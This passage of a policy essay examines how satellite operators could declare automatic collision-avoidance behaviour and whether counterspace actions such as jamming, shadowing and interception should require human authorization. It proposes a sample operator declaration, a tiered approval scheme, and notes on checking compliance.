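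Faster screening through TraCSS, the Office of Space Commerce's Traffic Coordination System for Space, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An operator that screens a new path quickly can also publish it quickly, so others spend less time relying on the old one. But a screening result applies only to the submitted path, so it gives no warning that a program is about to select a different one.

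NASA's handbook of best practices for avoiding collisions, published in December 2020, is advice for operators. In a comment to the FCC, NASA recommended the handbook and asked that a licensee share its flight paths, communicate about maneuvers and coordinate avoidance in advance. NASA also warned that independent autonomous systems might "coincidentally select a dangerous combination of mitigations", such as moving two satellites in the same direction. An operator can follow the handbook without anyone outside the company knowing which of its satellites maneuver automatically.

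License files contain more, but they are awkward to consult during a conjunction. The FCC's debris rules, published in the Federal Register (2020), required applicants to describe the extent to which their satellites could maneuver, and the agency asked for comments on requiring some satellites to have that ability. SpaceX's half-yearly reports give its threshold and the number of past maneuvers. None of this shows whether automatic avoidance is currently switched on for a given satellite.

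### Licenses, safety bundles and registries

The most detailed American proposal for sharing data comes from D'Amico, Bogdanowitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Space Safety and Sustainability*. They want a federal agency, possibly the FCC, to make a standard, machine-readable "safety bundle" a condition of every US satellite license. It would include the satellite's predicted paths and their uncertainty, planned maneuvers, signs of its intended next actions, whether it can maneuver, its size, and a working contact. US-based entities operate about 75% of active satellites, so an American rule would cover most of the traffic without a treaty.

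A month after that proposal, the FCC replaced its Part 25 satellite licensing rules with Part 100. According to FOD News, every licensee must now continuously send precise orbital data to an approved tracking service. If that is right, the United States has adopted an important part of the bundle. The document containing the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) order also asked for comments on further changes to Part 100, according to DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026). Commenters could propose one more field, for whether a person must approve the satellite's maneuvers.

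Ormsbee wants operators to disclose how far they rely on autonomy. He would enforce this through the licenses that the FCC already issues for radio frequencies and the Federal Aviation Administration for launches and reentries, which would be quicker than creating a new agency. He leaves open what operators would disclose and who would see it. Both details matter, because a company could tell the FCC that it relies "extensively" on automation without helping a controller who is watching one of its satellites approach.

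Licensing also has gaps. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA, 2025) has called for a new authorization regime because some activities in orbit don't clearly fall under any existing agency's authority. And a government can license only operators under its own jurisdiction, so other countries would need a matching rule, perhaps through a law like the European Union's proposed Space Act.

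Jesús Bernal Allende, a space lawyer who runs the firm IURUS Consulting, proposed a more ambitious plan in an interview with Kratos, which sells satellite ground systems. Every autonomous system would have an "authority profile" in a public registry, where other operators could look up what the system is allowed to do by itself, what it prioritizes, and when a person can override it. Actions within the registered authority would be lawful even without a person's approval at the time. The operator would be liable for actions outside that authority, even if they turned out to be helpful. An operator that didn't register would be fully liable for what its system did.

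He develops the idea of the registry in his book *CLA: Algorithmic Law for the Cosmos*. Part of his argument is that signal delays of more than 24 minutes make human control a fiction. That may be true for a distant probe, but it is irrelevant to satellites around the Earth, and the registry doesn't depend on it. A bigger worry is that he may have a commercial interest in the idea, since the registry and his firm are both called IURUS.

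His liability rule would also tempt operators to register very wide limits. Even a company that expects its satellites to need only small burns would be safest registering a huge maximum, because it would be liable for any burn that exceeded the maximum. Bernal says that overclaiming would expose operators to liability in a dispute. That seems unlikely for collision avoidance, since a satellite that never uses its full allowance hasn't harmed anyone. But wide limits would make the profile nearly useless to others. A regulator could counter this by comparing each operator's limits with its satellites' actual burns and asking it to justify a large difference.

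### A sample declaration

The declaration below is for an invented company, Halden, which flies 120 imaging satellites.

| Item | Halden's declaration |
| --- | --- |
| Satellites covered | Halden 1 to 120, while between 520 and 540 kilometers up. Satellites climbing after launch or descending for disposal move only when a controller orders it. |
| Human authorization | Halden's flight director has approved avoidance burns in advance, within the limits below. Fixed rules choose each burn. |
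| What triggers a move | A conjunction whose Pc exceeds Halden's threshold. The licensing agency knows the threshold, but Halden does not publish it. Nothing else triggers an automatic burn. |
| Largest permitted move | A total speed change of 2 centimeters a second in any 24 hours, forward or backward along the orbit. A controller must approve anything larger. |
| Checks and notice | Halden screens the new path before the burn and publishes it at least one hour before. |
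| Who gives way | Halden moves and the other operator holds course, unless both satellites avoid collisions automatically. In that case, add their catalog numbers. If the sum is even, the satellite with the higher number moves. If it is odd, the one with the lower number moves. |
| If nobody has moved | If the satellite that should move has no new published path six hours before the closest approach, the duty controllers agree by phone who will move. |
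| Current status | Each published path carries a flag: automatic avoidance on, automatic avoidance off, or unable to maneuver. The flag lapses after 12 hours. |
| When the limits expire | March 31, 2027, or three days after Halden publishes new ones. |
| Human contact | The duty controller, at any hour, who can switch off automatic avoidance or promise that a satellite will hold course. |

The size limit is the most useful item that today's sources lack. If a Halden satellite used its whole allowance in a single burn, a day later it would be off its published position by about

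3 × 0.02 m/s × 86,400 s ≈ 5,200 m

ahead or behind, but by less than 100 meters up or down. Another operator could therefore check a strip of about five kilometers on either side of the published position and be confident that no automatic burn in that time would take the satellite outside it, apart from the usual tracking errors. If the other operator knew only that the satellite could maneuver, it couldn't draw such a boundary.

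The catalog-number rule is meant to keep two automatic satellites from both dodging or both waiting. Every tracked object has its own number, so the two programs will always pick the same satellite to move, even if they can't communicate. A simpler rule would make the satellite with the higher number move every time, but that would put most of the burden on newcomers. The catalog-number rule works only if both operators use the same version, so a regulator or standards body would have to choose one for everybody.

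An autonomous-mode flag would work like the lights ships use to declare their condition. A vessel that can't steer shows two red lights at night, and other ships keep clear without knowing what has gone wrong. Satellite operators could likewise act on the flag without understanding the software behind it. The Aerospace Corporation (2023) studied the sea collision rules and found that several could be adapted to decide which satellite should move and to help operators resolve confusion.

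### Would the limits help an attacker?

An adversary that knew a satellite's trigger could arrange passes just risky enough to make it move, using up its fuel and interrupting its work. The daily limit would protect most of the fuel. A satellite with enough fuel to change its speed by a total of 100 meters per second could use its full allowance of 2 centimeters per second every day for almost 14 years. The interruptions could do more harm, since an imaging satellite may have to stop taking pictures while it turns and fires its thruster.

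The same limit could also help an attacker, who would know that Halden's software can't make a large move and could delay their last burn until only a large move would help. With ten minutes left, a change of 2 centimeters a second would shift the satellite about 12 meters. A controller would have to approve a larger move, and might not notice in time. Halden can accept this because few people want to ram an imaging satellite, but an operator of missile-warning satellites might reasonably refuse to publish such a limit.

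Halden also keeps its collision probability (Pc) threshold private. Other operators lose little by this, because they couldn't use the number to predict a maneuver. Pc depends so heavily on tracking data that two operators watching the same pass can calculate values that differ by a factor of thousands. Other operators can apply the size limit and the rule on who gives way without calculating Pc.

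Secrecy wouldn't stop a determined adversary from finding the threshold by experiment. Suppose the adversary knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000. If it could calculate the same Pc as its target, it could fly a first test pass at 1 in 100,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and see whether the satellite moved. Each further pass would halve the remaining range, and four passes in total would narrow the threshold to within a factor of two. In practice the adversary would need more passes because it wouldn't have the target's data, and the target's operator would probably notice the pattern.

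SpaceX has already made a compromise of this kind by publishing its probability threshold but not its distance criteria. Bernal would let anyone look up a system's decision parameters, which would give attackers more information than neighboring operators need. The licensing agency has a better reason to know the threshold, because it needs to judge whether the satellites' burns remove more risk than they add. An investigator would also need the threshold after a collision.

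### Can anyone check it?

Radar can't show whether a person or software chose a burn. Halden could declare its satellites automatic while a controller approved every move, or declare them human-controlled while software made the decisions, and nobody outside the company would know.

Neighboring operators could check most of the other items. A burn that changes a satellite's speed by two centimeters a second moves it about 2.6 kilometers in 12 hours, which good tracking will detect. If they saw a burn twice that size, they couldn't tell whether a controller had approved it, as the declaration requires, but they would know to ask Halden. Time stamps would show whether Halden had published the new path an hour before the burn. Both operators would know who should have given way. A neighbor planning its own satellite's path needs these facts much more than it needs to know whether a person or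 software decided on the maneuver, and NASA seems to have agreed when it accepted maneuvers of either kind.

Limits that others can check would also make it harder to blame software for a deliberate approach. If one of Halden's satellites followed another satellite for days, Halden couldn't explain this as automatic avoidance, because its declaration rules that out. It would have to admit that the system had malfunctioned or that someone had ordered the approach.

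An investigator would need the operator's records to find out who decided. In Kratos' podcast *How Is Space Law Adapting to Autonomous Missions?*, Bernal distinguishes explaining a decision in plain language from reconstructing it. Engineers may never be able to explain the decisions of a complex learned model. To reconstruct one, they need the inputs, the model version and the logs, and he would require every operator to keep them. He would also presume that any decision made while logs were missing was invalid until the operator proved otherwise. Without some penalty, an operator could benefit from losing its records, though this one seems harsh when a solar storm has wiped a satellite's memory. NASA and SpaceX have a milder version, an agreement to help each other investigate any close call.

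### Keeping it current

A declaration can go out of date within hours. In 2021 SpaceX switched off automatic avoidance on one satellite for a single encounter with a OneWeb satellite, so a notice describing its usual practice would have been wrong when OneWeb needed it. A declaration can also become outdated when an operator changes a threshold, loads new software or loses a thruster.

Halden's declaration therefore separates the limits, which change every few months, from the status flag, which is renewed with each flight path. SpaceX publishes its paths every hour, so adding a flag would take almost no extra effort. The NASA agreement also handles slow and fast changes separately. Amending it requires two signatures, but SpaceX uses Space-Track.org to report that a satellite can no longer maneuver.

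A wrong flag can be worse than none. If OneWeb wrongly believed that Starlink's automatic avoidance was off, both satellites might move, and if it wrongly believed that avoidance was on, both might hold course. Halden's flag therefore lapses after 12 hours. An operator that finds an expired flag should treat the satellite's behavior as unknown and call the duty controller, who must have the authority to give a reliable answer. Three days' notice of new limits gives other operators time to update their software. In an emergency, however, Halden should be free to switch automatic avoidance off at once, provided it changes the flag.

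Learned models make the long-term part harder. Bernal points out that retraining can change a system after a regulator has approved it, and he recommends that regulators reassess it periodically. An engineer might retrain a network overnight and not be able to describe how its choices had changed. A fixed filter between the network and the thruster, like the one in the STARS program, would let the operator keep the same published limits through every retraining. The declaration would then describe the filter, and other operators could rely on the declaration even if nobody fully understood the network.

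### Would armed forces take part?

Military operators have good reasons not to declare an autonomous mode. A published limit on how far a satellite will dodge would help anyone planning to attack it, and a flag showing that it can react without its controllers would reveal something about how it behaves when its link is jammed. A licensing rule wouldn't compel them to declare the mode, since the FCC doesn't license satellites that the US Defense Department owns. However, companies that sell satellite services to the military do need an FCC license, according to Breaking Defense (2026), so the rule would still cover some satellites that armed forces depend on.

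A declaration could also be much less detailed than Halden's. An armed force might say only that certain satellites may maneuver without notice, and give a staffed phone number. This would reveal no threshold or limit, but it would still have been an improvement on 2021, when neither side seems to have reached the other before China's space station moved.

Civil declarations would be useful even if every armed force refused to make them. In the earlier example, 25 hostile satellites and 95 innocent ones made close approaches, so an approaching satellite had a 21% chance of being hostile. Suppose that 76 of the innocent satellites had stayed within declarations published by their operators, and that none of the hostile ones had. An observer could set those 76 aside, leaving 44 satellites, of which 25 (57%) would be hostile.

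A clever attacker would publish a declaration too. If 10 of the 25 hostile satellites kept within declared limits while they approached, 15 of the 34 undeclared approaches (44%) would be hostile, as would 10 of the 86 declared ones (about 12%). The observer would still learn something from the declarations, but couldn't treat one as proof that an approach wasn't hostile.

These figures show a risk for an armed force that doesn't declare its harmless satellites. As civil operators declare theirs, an undeclared approach looks more suspicious, and the 19 innocent satellites without declarations are more likely to be mistaken for attackers. A military operator might decide that a declaration with little detail is better than taking that risk.

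## Should counterspace actions require human authorization?

The automatic burns in Halden's declaration only move its own satellites out of the way. A counterspace action interferes with someone else's satellite, so a mistake can disable another country's satellite or start a conflict. The main rules on military autonomy leave open whether a person must approve each such action or may approve a class of them in advance. They also barely cover much of what military satellites do.

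Four cases show how far those rules reach. In each, software selects and starts a military satellite's action: making an evasive burn, shadowing another country's satellite, jamming that satellite's signals, or firing an interceptor.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The most detailed rule is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard doesn't require anyone to approve each shot, so a commander who switches on a weapon for a limited time and area, knowing what it will attack, may have exercised enough judgment.

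Most autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or get an operator's input. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

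The directive applies in space, since its glossary lists space platforms among those that people can operate remotely. It also covers non-lethal force and "non-kinetic" force, which works without physical impact. But it excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities, and any system that isn't a weapon.

An evasive burn by an unarmed satellite therefore falls outside the directive. So does shadowing by an unarmed inspection satellite, even if it spends weeks a kilometer from another country's missile-warning satellite. Inspection and repair satellites could both ram a target, but whether the Pentagon calls one a weapon probably depends on what it built the satellite to do. If an inspection satellite carries a weapon, the directive applies to how it selects and engages targets, though following a target doesn't count as engaging it.

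The directive covers jamming but subjects it to less scrutiny. An autonomous system that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment needs no senior review if it complies with the Pentagon's separate policy on non-lethal weapons. This exemption is reasonable for a device that stalls a truck, but it could also cover a jammer that cuts off a missile-warning satellite, where the consequences could be far worse. If American forces cut the same link with a cyberattack, the directive wouldn't apply.

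An interceptor is a weapon by any definition. If an operator picks the target and the interceptor only homes in on it, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The same is true if the operator picks a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. Three named satellites would presumably count as such a group. An interceptor instructed to attack "any satellite that comes within 50 kilometers" would be autonomous, because the operator would not have picked a specific target or group.

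One exemption might let even that interceptor skip the senior reviews. It covers operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous "vehicles and/or vessels" against equipment, and it doesn't require the attack to be urgent. If a satellite counts as a vehicle, which the directive leaves unclear, a "bodyguard" satellite that shot at approaching satellites could qualify. However, the operator must be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage, even during failures, which the directive says can include jamming and degraded communications. An interceptor designed to keep fighting after losing its link would have trouble meeting that condition, so it would probably need the senior reviews.

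The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. No revised version seems to be public, though one may exist. The memorandum calls for military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Software that starts its own attacks could meet that definition if a person were watching it and able to intervene, but a satellite could not if an enemy had jammed its link.

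### Nobody dies when a satellite does

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have a different gap. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, and their official subject is *lethal* autonomous weapon systems. Anti-satellite weapons may fall outside that subject, because almost every satellite is uncrewed and destroying one would normally kill nobody.

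*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes how states disagreed during 2025 over the word "lethal" in the working definition. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it. Most states wanted to delete it, partly because it might exempt weapons that damage objects or injure people without killing them. To get around the dispute, the International Committee of the Red Cross suggested adding that weapons without lethal effects are not excluded. The suggestion received wide support, including initial support from Israel and the United States. If the final definition includes this addition, it would probably cover an autonomous interceptor that hits satellites.

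Jamming might still not be covered, because it usually causes neither injury nor physical damage. Evasion and shadowing would not be covered, since neither is an attack. The talks also concentrate on international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, but satellites shadow and jam each other in peacetime too.

A dispute over whether to include the word "identify" in the definition of autonomous weapons could matter more in orbit than on the ground. India, Japan and Singapore prefer a definition limited to weapons that identify, select and engage targets. On a battlefield, identifying a target means telling a tank from a bus. For satellites, ground networks have already assigned a catalog number to every object they track. An interceptor could receive a list of hostile satellites' numbers and choose among them without identifying anything itself. The narrower definition might therefore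 miss a highly autonomous weapon. Most other states avoid this problem by arguing that selecting a target includes identifying it.

The draft calls for "context-appropriate human control and judgment" over the weapons it does cover. Most states endorsed that phrase, but they disagree about its legal force. Austria and Pakistan think humanitarian law already requires such control, while the United States considers it only a helpful way to comply with that law. A government could plausibly argue that a short warning time or a lost communications link is part of the context, which would allow humans to give approval in advance.

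No binding rule is close. The convention's review conference ended on November 21, 2026, by giving experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). In October, 163 states had called for negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* relays a Reuters report that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the binding approach. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them can block a binding rule.

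The third set of rules is the 2023 US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It is voluntary, and its title isn't limited to weapons. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) quotes its commitment that senior officials "effectively and appropriately oversee the development and deployment of military AI capabilities". An official could oversee a program in this way without approving any particular action. The clause also refers to AI, so a state could argue that it doesn't cover a satellite that jams or dodges by a fixed rule.

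| What the software does | Directive 3000.09 | UN draft | 2023 declaration's oversight clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes an evasive burn | Doesn't apply to an unarmed satellite | Doesn't apply | Applies if the satellite uses AI |
| Shadows another satellite | Doesn't apply to an unarmed satellite | Doesn't apply | Applies if the satellite uses AI |
| Jams another satellite | Applies, probably without senior review | Doubtful, because jamming usually breaks nothing | Applies if the jammer uses AI |
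| Fires an interceptor at a satellite | Applies, with senior review if software picks the target and no exemption fits | Probably applies if states delete or clarify "lethal" | Applies if the interceptor uses AI |

Neither the directive nor the UN draft would require a person to approve shadowing another satellite. This is their worst omission, because shadowing puts a satellite in position to attack and frightens the other side.

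### Why let software act?

The best argument for delegation is that a satellite can lose its link to human operators. The Space Review's June essay argues that if a satellite needs permission to defend itself, an enemy can jam the link before attacking. Requiring fresh approval would then protect the attacker, who could rely on the satellite to do nothing.

A second, narrower argument against requiring human authorization is that warnings can be short. Most events in orbit leave hours to respond, but a cloud of pellets or a last-minute attack from a crossing orbit may not.

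American military planners also expect fighting in general to speed up. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine approved in April. The revision envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that faster warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That statement may not cover the future systems the doctrine describes, but an adversary who read both would have reason to plan for those systems.

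Armed forces already have a precedent in air defense. Bode traces automated air defense to the 1960s, when navies worried that crews could not react fast enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles. Ship-mounted guns such as the American Phalanx and the Russian AK-630M can track and target automatically. If a ship may shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for an officer's approval, it seems odd to deny a satellite the same protection.

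The analogy to shipboard missile defense fits an object that is seconds from impact and still steering toward the satellite, but it fits poorly when another satellite has merely come close and may be harmless. Debris weakens the analogy further. The remains of an intercepted missile fall into the sea, but a satellite that destroyed a nearby satellite would scatter fragments through its own orbit, and those fragments could then destroy it.

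Lost links and short warnings are strong reasons to let software dodge, switch frequency and perhaps confuse a weapon in its final approach, but they don't justify letting it attack a satellite that might be harmless.

### Why insist on a person?

A person can know things about a foreign satellite's intent that onboard sensors can't measure, because intent is often a political question. The sensors may show that the foreign satellite has closed to 20 kilometers and keeps following, but they won't show that its government called an hour ago to report a stuck thruster, or that the two countries are about to sign a ceasefire.

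A software error can also affect many satellites at once. An officer who misreads one approach may attack one satellite, but a hundred satellites running the same faulty program may all misread the same event, such as a solar storm that disturbs their sensors, and attack at the same time. The other side could hardly take that many attacks for an accident. If its own satellites also responded automatically, the fighting could spread before anyone on either side understood how it began.

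The value of human approval depends on the quality of the review. In the earlier example, 95 innocent satellites made close approaches. Suppose software wrongly recommends attacking 2% of them, or about two satellites in the period.

| Review of each recommendation | Innocent satellites attacked |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.9 |
| A person who stops one mistake in ten | 1.7 |
| A person who stops nine mistakes in ten | 0.2 |

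An officer with a few seconds and the same data as the software belongs in the middle row. Bode finds that air defense crews are often in this position. They spend long periods watching with nothing useful to do, and then may have only a couple of seconds to make a decision using a system they don't fully understand. She links such problems to failures including the downing of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, by systems that people were helping to operate.

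Bode warns that although all states endorse human control, they have lowered what the norm requires by accepting rushed approvals as human control for decades. Space forces could do the same, though they have less excuse. Human approval is worth more in most counterspace decisions than in air defense because there is more time to decide. An officer deciding whether to attack a satellite that has been following another for three days, for example, has time to get different data, ask a lawyer and call the owner.

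Accountability is a weaker reason to require a person's approval every time. According to Bruun and colleagues, the UN expert group agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". But a named commander can also be accountable for limits approved in advance, provided they are precise. A commander who authorized "up to ten minutes of jamming against these two satellites" is clearly responsible for that jamming, while one who authorized "defensive measures" can honestly say that nobody intended the particular action taken.

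### What thirty seconds costs an interceptor

The United States plans to demonstrate space-based interceptors in 2028, so it has to decide soon whether to require human authorization for counterspace actions. The interceptors are mainly meant to hit ballistic missiles, preferably while the missiles' engines are still burning, before they can release warheads and decoys. Shooting down a missile isn't a counterspace action, but an interceptor that can do it could probably also hit a satellite in low orbit.

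Waiting for human approval reduces how far an interceptor can travel to hit a missile while it is still burning. Suppose a missile burns for 180 seconds, sensors need 45 seconds to detect and track it, and an interceptor averages 4 kilometers a second. If nobody has to approve the shot, the interceptor has 135 seconds to fly and can reach a missile 540 kilometers away. Each second spent on approval shortens that reach by 4 kilometers. The area one interceptor covers shrinks with the square of its reach, so the fleet has to grow to keep one in range of the launch site.

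| Time for approval | Interceptor's reach | Fleet needed, compared with no approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 540 km | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 420 km | 1.7 times |
| 60 seconds | 300 km | 3.2 times |
| 90 seconds | 180 km | 9 times |

The figures are illustrative and ignore the time an interceptor takes to accelerate, but they show why a government might remove people from the decision even if nobody argues that software has better judgment. Allowing a minute for human thought would more than triple the number of interceptors needed, and the person would be deciding under the conditions Bode describes. Advance approval for a particular launch area during a declared alert seems to be the realistic choice against missiles.

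A satellite's orbit is predictable for hours, so a decision to shoot at one doesn't face the three-minute deadline that applies to a rising missile. The same interceptor could therefore operate under two rules, with advance approval for rising missiles and a new human decision for anything in orbit. The software would have to distinguish missiles from objects in orbit, but the object most easily mistaken for a missile is a rocket launching a satellite. Space rockets launch almost daily, sometimes with people aboard, and for the first few minutes they climb on a bright flame as missiles do. This is one reason to limit advance approval to a specific area and a short alert period, and to check it against announced launches.

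Directive 3000.09 would probably require the full senior reviews for a missile shield that chose its own targets. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons used for "local defense" of staffed installations against urgent or massed attacks, even if the weapons are located elsewhere. But a shield defending North America would be hard to describe as local defense.

### Authority that shrinks as the data get worse

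Oktenli offers a middle way between requiring human approval for every action and delegating every action to software. He wrote about collision avoidance, so his separation of evidence, decision and authority needs some adapting to cover weapons. He adds a useful principle, "authority contraction", under which the software should be allowed to do less when tracking data get old, models disagree, communication with other operators fails, or nobody knows whether the other object can maneuver, even if time is running out. It can still keep watching, ask for new observations, prepare options and carry out the safest response that its operators have already approved for poor data.

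The earlier rule of thumb was to respond only if the chance of hostility exceeds C / (C + L), where C is the harm of a mistaken response and L is the harm of ignoring a real attack. Suppose the best estimate of that chance is 70%, but the true figure might plausibly lie between 60% and 80% with fresh data, or between 10% and 95% with stale data. A cautious program responds only if the low end of the range, 60% with fresh data or 10% with stale data, exceeds C / (C + L).

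| Response | Assumed harm of a mistake | Chance of hostility needed | Fresh data (60–80%) | Stale data (10–95%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dodge | C is one-twentieth of L | About 5% | Passes | Passes |
| Jam | C is half of L | 33% | Passes | Fails |
| Destroy | C is four times L | 80% | Fails | Fails |

The best estimate stayed at 70%, but jamming was no longer permitted when the data got worse. A program that used only the 70% figure would have jammed either way. A program that used the top of the range, acting whenever an attack couldn't be ruled out, would have prohibited destroying the other satellite with fresh data but allowed it with stale data. An engineer worried about losing an expensive satellite might well choose this second program, even though it allows more force when the evidence is weaker.

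The Space Review's June essay instead emphasizes the need for an "authority architecture", meaning rules in doctrine and software that define what a machine may decide in each situation, on what legal basis, and which commander is responsible. According to the essay, the Space Force's main doctrine document of April 2025 defines orbital warfare but omits such rules. The essay uses Jackal, a maneuverable spacecraft from the company True Anomaly, to raise the question of who holds the authority if a spacecraft decides by itself to approach a hostile system. It recommends putting thresholds into doctrine, building physical locks into new spacecraft, and having commanders audit decisions once the communications link returns.

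These headings are sensible, but the essay gives no thresholds for them. It also ends by promoting a framework, AUTHREX, so its claim that such an architecture is urgently needed deserves some caution.

Oktenli's principle of authority contraction conflicts with the essay's argument about what a satellite should do when it loses its communications link. Under Oktenli's principle, the satellite should do less, while the essay argues that it must decide for itself. Both can be right if the answer depends on the action. If a satellite can't dodge after losing its link, an enemy has a reason to jam it. But allowing a satellite to attack after losing its link is much more dangerous, because accidental interference or a broken antenna could then start a war. A satellite that loses its link should therefore keep most of its power to protect itself but lose its power to harm others.

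A physical lock could enforce the second half. An interceptor might need a code from the ground that expired after 15 minutes, so that losing contact would disarm it automatically. The lock would also protect against faulty software, which couldn't bypass a missing code if engineers had built the lock properly.

### From a dodge to an attack

The table applies these ideas to a military satellite. The ranks and times are suggestions that a government could reasonably change. It is more important that actions require more recent and more senior approval as they become harder to reverse and more likely to harm others.

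| Action | Who approves it, and when | If the link fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close a shutter or switch frequency | The satellite's commander, in advance | The satellite carries on |
| Make a small evasive burn | The commander, in advance, with limits on size, direction and total fuel | The satellite carries on until its fuel allowance runs out |
| Make a large evasive burn or leave its post | The duty officer, each time | The satellite moves only if its own sensors detect an object steering toward it, and within a separate emergency limit |
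| Shadow a foreign satellite | A senior commander approves the target, minimum distance and end date, and software may choose the burns | The satellite withdraws along a route that controllers chose beforehand |
| Confuse the sensor of a weapon about to hit | The commander, in advance, for objects on a collision course that are still steering | The satellite carries on |
| Jam a satellite | A senior commander, each time, for a named target, frequency and period | Jamming stops at the end of the approved period, and no new jamming starts |
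| Intercept a rising missile | National leaders, in advance, for one launch area and a short alert, while an officer watches and can stop it | An alert already in force runs until it expires, and no new one begins |
| Permanently damage or destroy a satellite | National leaders, each time | The weapon does not fire |

Shadowing ranks high in the table even though it damages nothing. A person should choose which satellite to follow, because a satellite that picked its own targets could create a diplomatic crisis before any official involved knew about it. Software may choose the individual burns, since a person would add little by approving each one. The requirement to withdraw after losing contact keeps a satellite from pursuing another once its owner can no longer call it off.

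Missile defense is the hardest case. If interceptors disarmed as soon as they lost contact, an enemy would try to jam them just before launching its missiles, but if they stayed armed, a false alarm could lead to a shot nobody could stop. Keeping them armed for only a few minutes after losing contact would limit both dangers but remove neither. Laser links between satellites would help more than any rule because they are much harder to jam.

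Under the last row, a satellite attacked from orbit while its link was down could dodge and confuse the attacker's sensors, but it could not shoot back. Some officers would object that this leaves a gap. If the satellite were lost, its government could still respond hours later, with people deciding how. Not shooting back in the first minute could mean losing a satellite, but shooting at the wrong object could do far more harm.

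### Could anyone check?

If a state promised to require human authorization, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it broke that promise. They can detect an engine burn or jamming but, as with civil satellites' maneuvers, not whether a human approved it.

Observers can sometimes use timing to disprove a claim that people approve each action, but they can't use it to confirm one. If a satellite starts jamming half a second after another satellite crosses a set boundary, nobody can have approved that particular action. A 20-minute delay doesn't show that someone did, because software can be programmed to wait. A rival would also have to provoke the satellite to run this test, which is a poor way to build confidence.

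Outsiders have learned little about how the Pentagon applies even its published directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review introduced by the original 2012 directive. When civil society groups asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual weapons. Either the Pentagon had built no weapon that needed the review, or it had built one and would not disclose it.

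A manufacturer's account may not settle how a weapon operated either. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, to strike without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator carries out the drone's missions. Bode notes that the company had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". If people can't establish how a drone operated on a battlefield, they will find it harder to do so for a satellite that nobody can recover and whose software the owner can replace by radio.

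States have sometimes made such promises about nuclear weapons anyway. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control that decision. Neither commitment came with inspections. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to help launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead, and experts still disagree about how much it left to people.

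The nuclear promises are believable mainly because leaders have their own reasons to keep them. No president wants a computer to start a nuclear war, and governments required codes and multiple officers to use the weapons long before anybody asked for a pledge on AI. Counterspace actions don't create the same fear. Jamming is common and reversible, and a junior commander might hand it to software to save staff. A state that made a general promise to keep humans in control of counterspace actions would probably weaken it gradually by making convenient exceptions, and outsiders couldn't tell when the state had broken it.

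A promise to require human authorization only for destructive attacks on satellites would last longer than a broader one, since such attacks are rare and leaders would want to make that decision themselves. The satellites that warn of nuclear attack deserve the most protection. If software blinded one during a crisis, a human would still decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, as the pledges require, but with much worse information and perhaps a mistaken belief that the other side had started the war. A state could go further and promise never to attack these satellites. Other countries could not check whether a human had approved an attack, but if they could trace the attack to that state, they would know it had broken its promise.

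## Can notification and consultation keep up with automatic reactions?

A government that can't check who or what approved another country's maneuver can still ask about it. How automation affects that conversation depends on when the governments talk.

| Message | Example | What automation changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice before a maneuver | "Our satellite will raise its orbit on Tuesday" | Planned burns are unaffected. Nobody can announce a particular reaction before the software has chosen it, but an operator can announce the kind of reaction. |
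| Contact during an encounter | "Please hold course while we move" | This breaks down if software on both sides reacts faster than people can reach each other. |
| Explanation afterward | "It moved to avoid debris" | This still works, and good logs make it easier, but a learned model's choice is hard to explain. |

*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reports that each Starlink satellite recalculated its path about every ten minutes and usually made a burn within about five hours of settling on it. Satellites that were climbing or descending did so within about an hour. An operator that relied on the US military's eight-hour screening cycle could therefore learn of a burn after it had happened. This delay is manageable if the other satellite holds course. But if both fleets replan this quickly, neither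 can tell the other its plans in time, and the paper calls the situation "simply not resolvable" with the methods then in use.

### How a warning travels now

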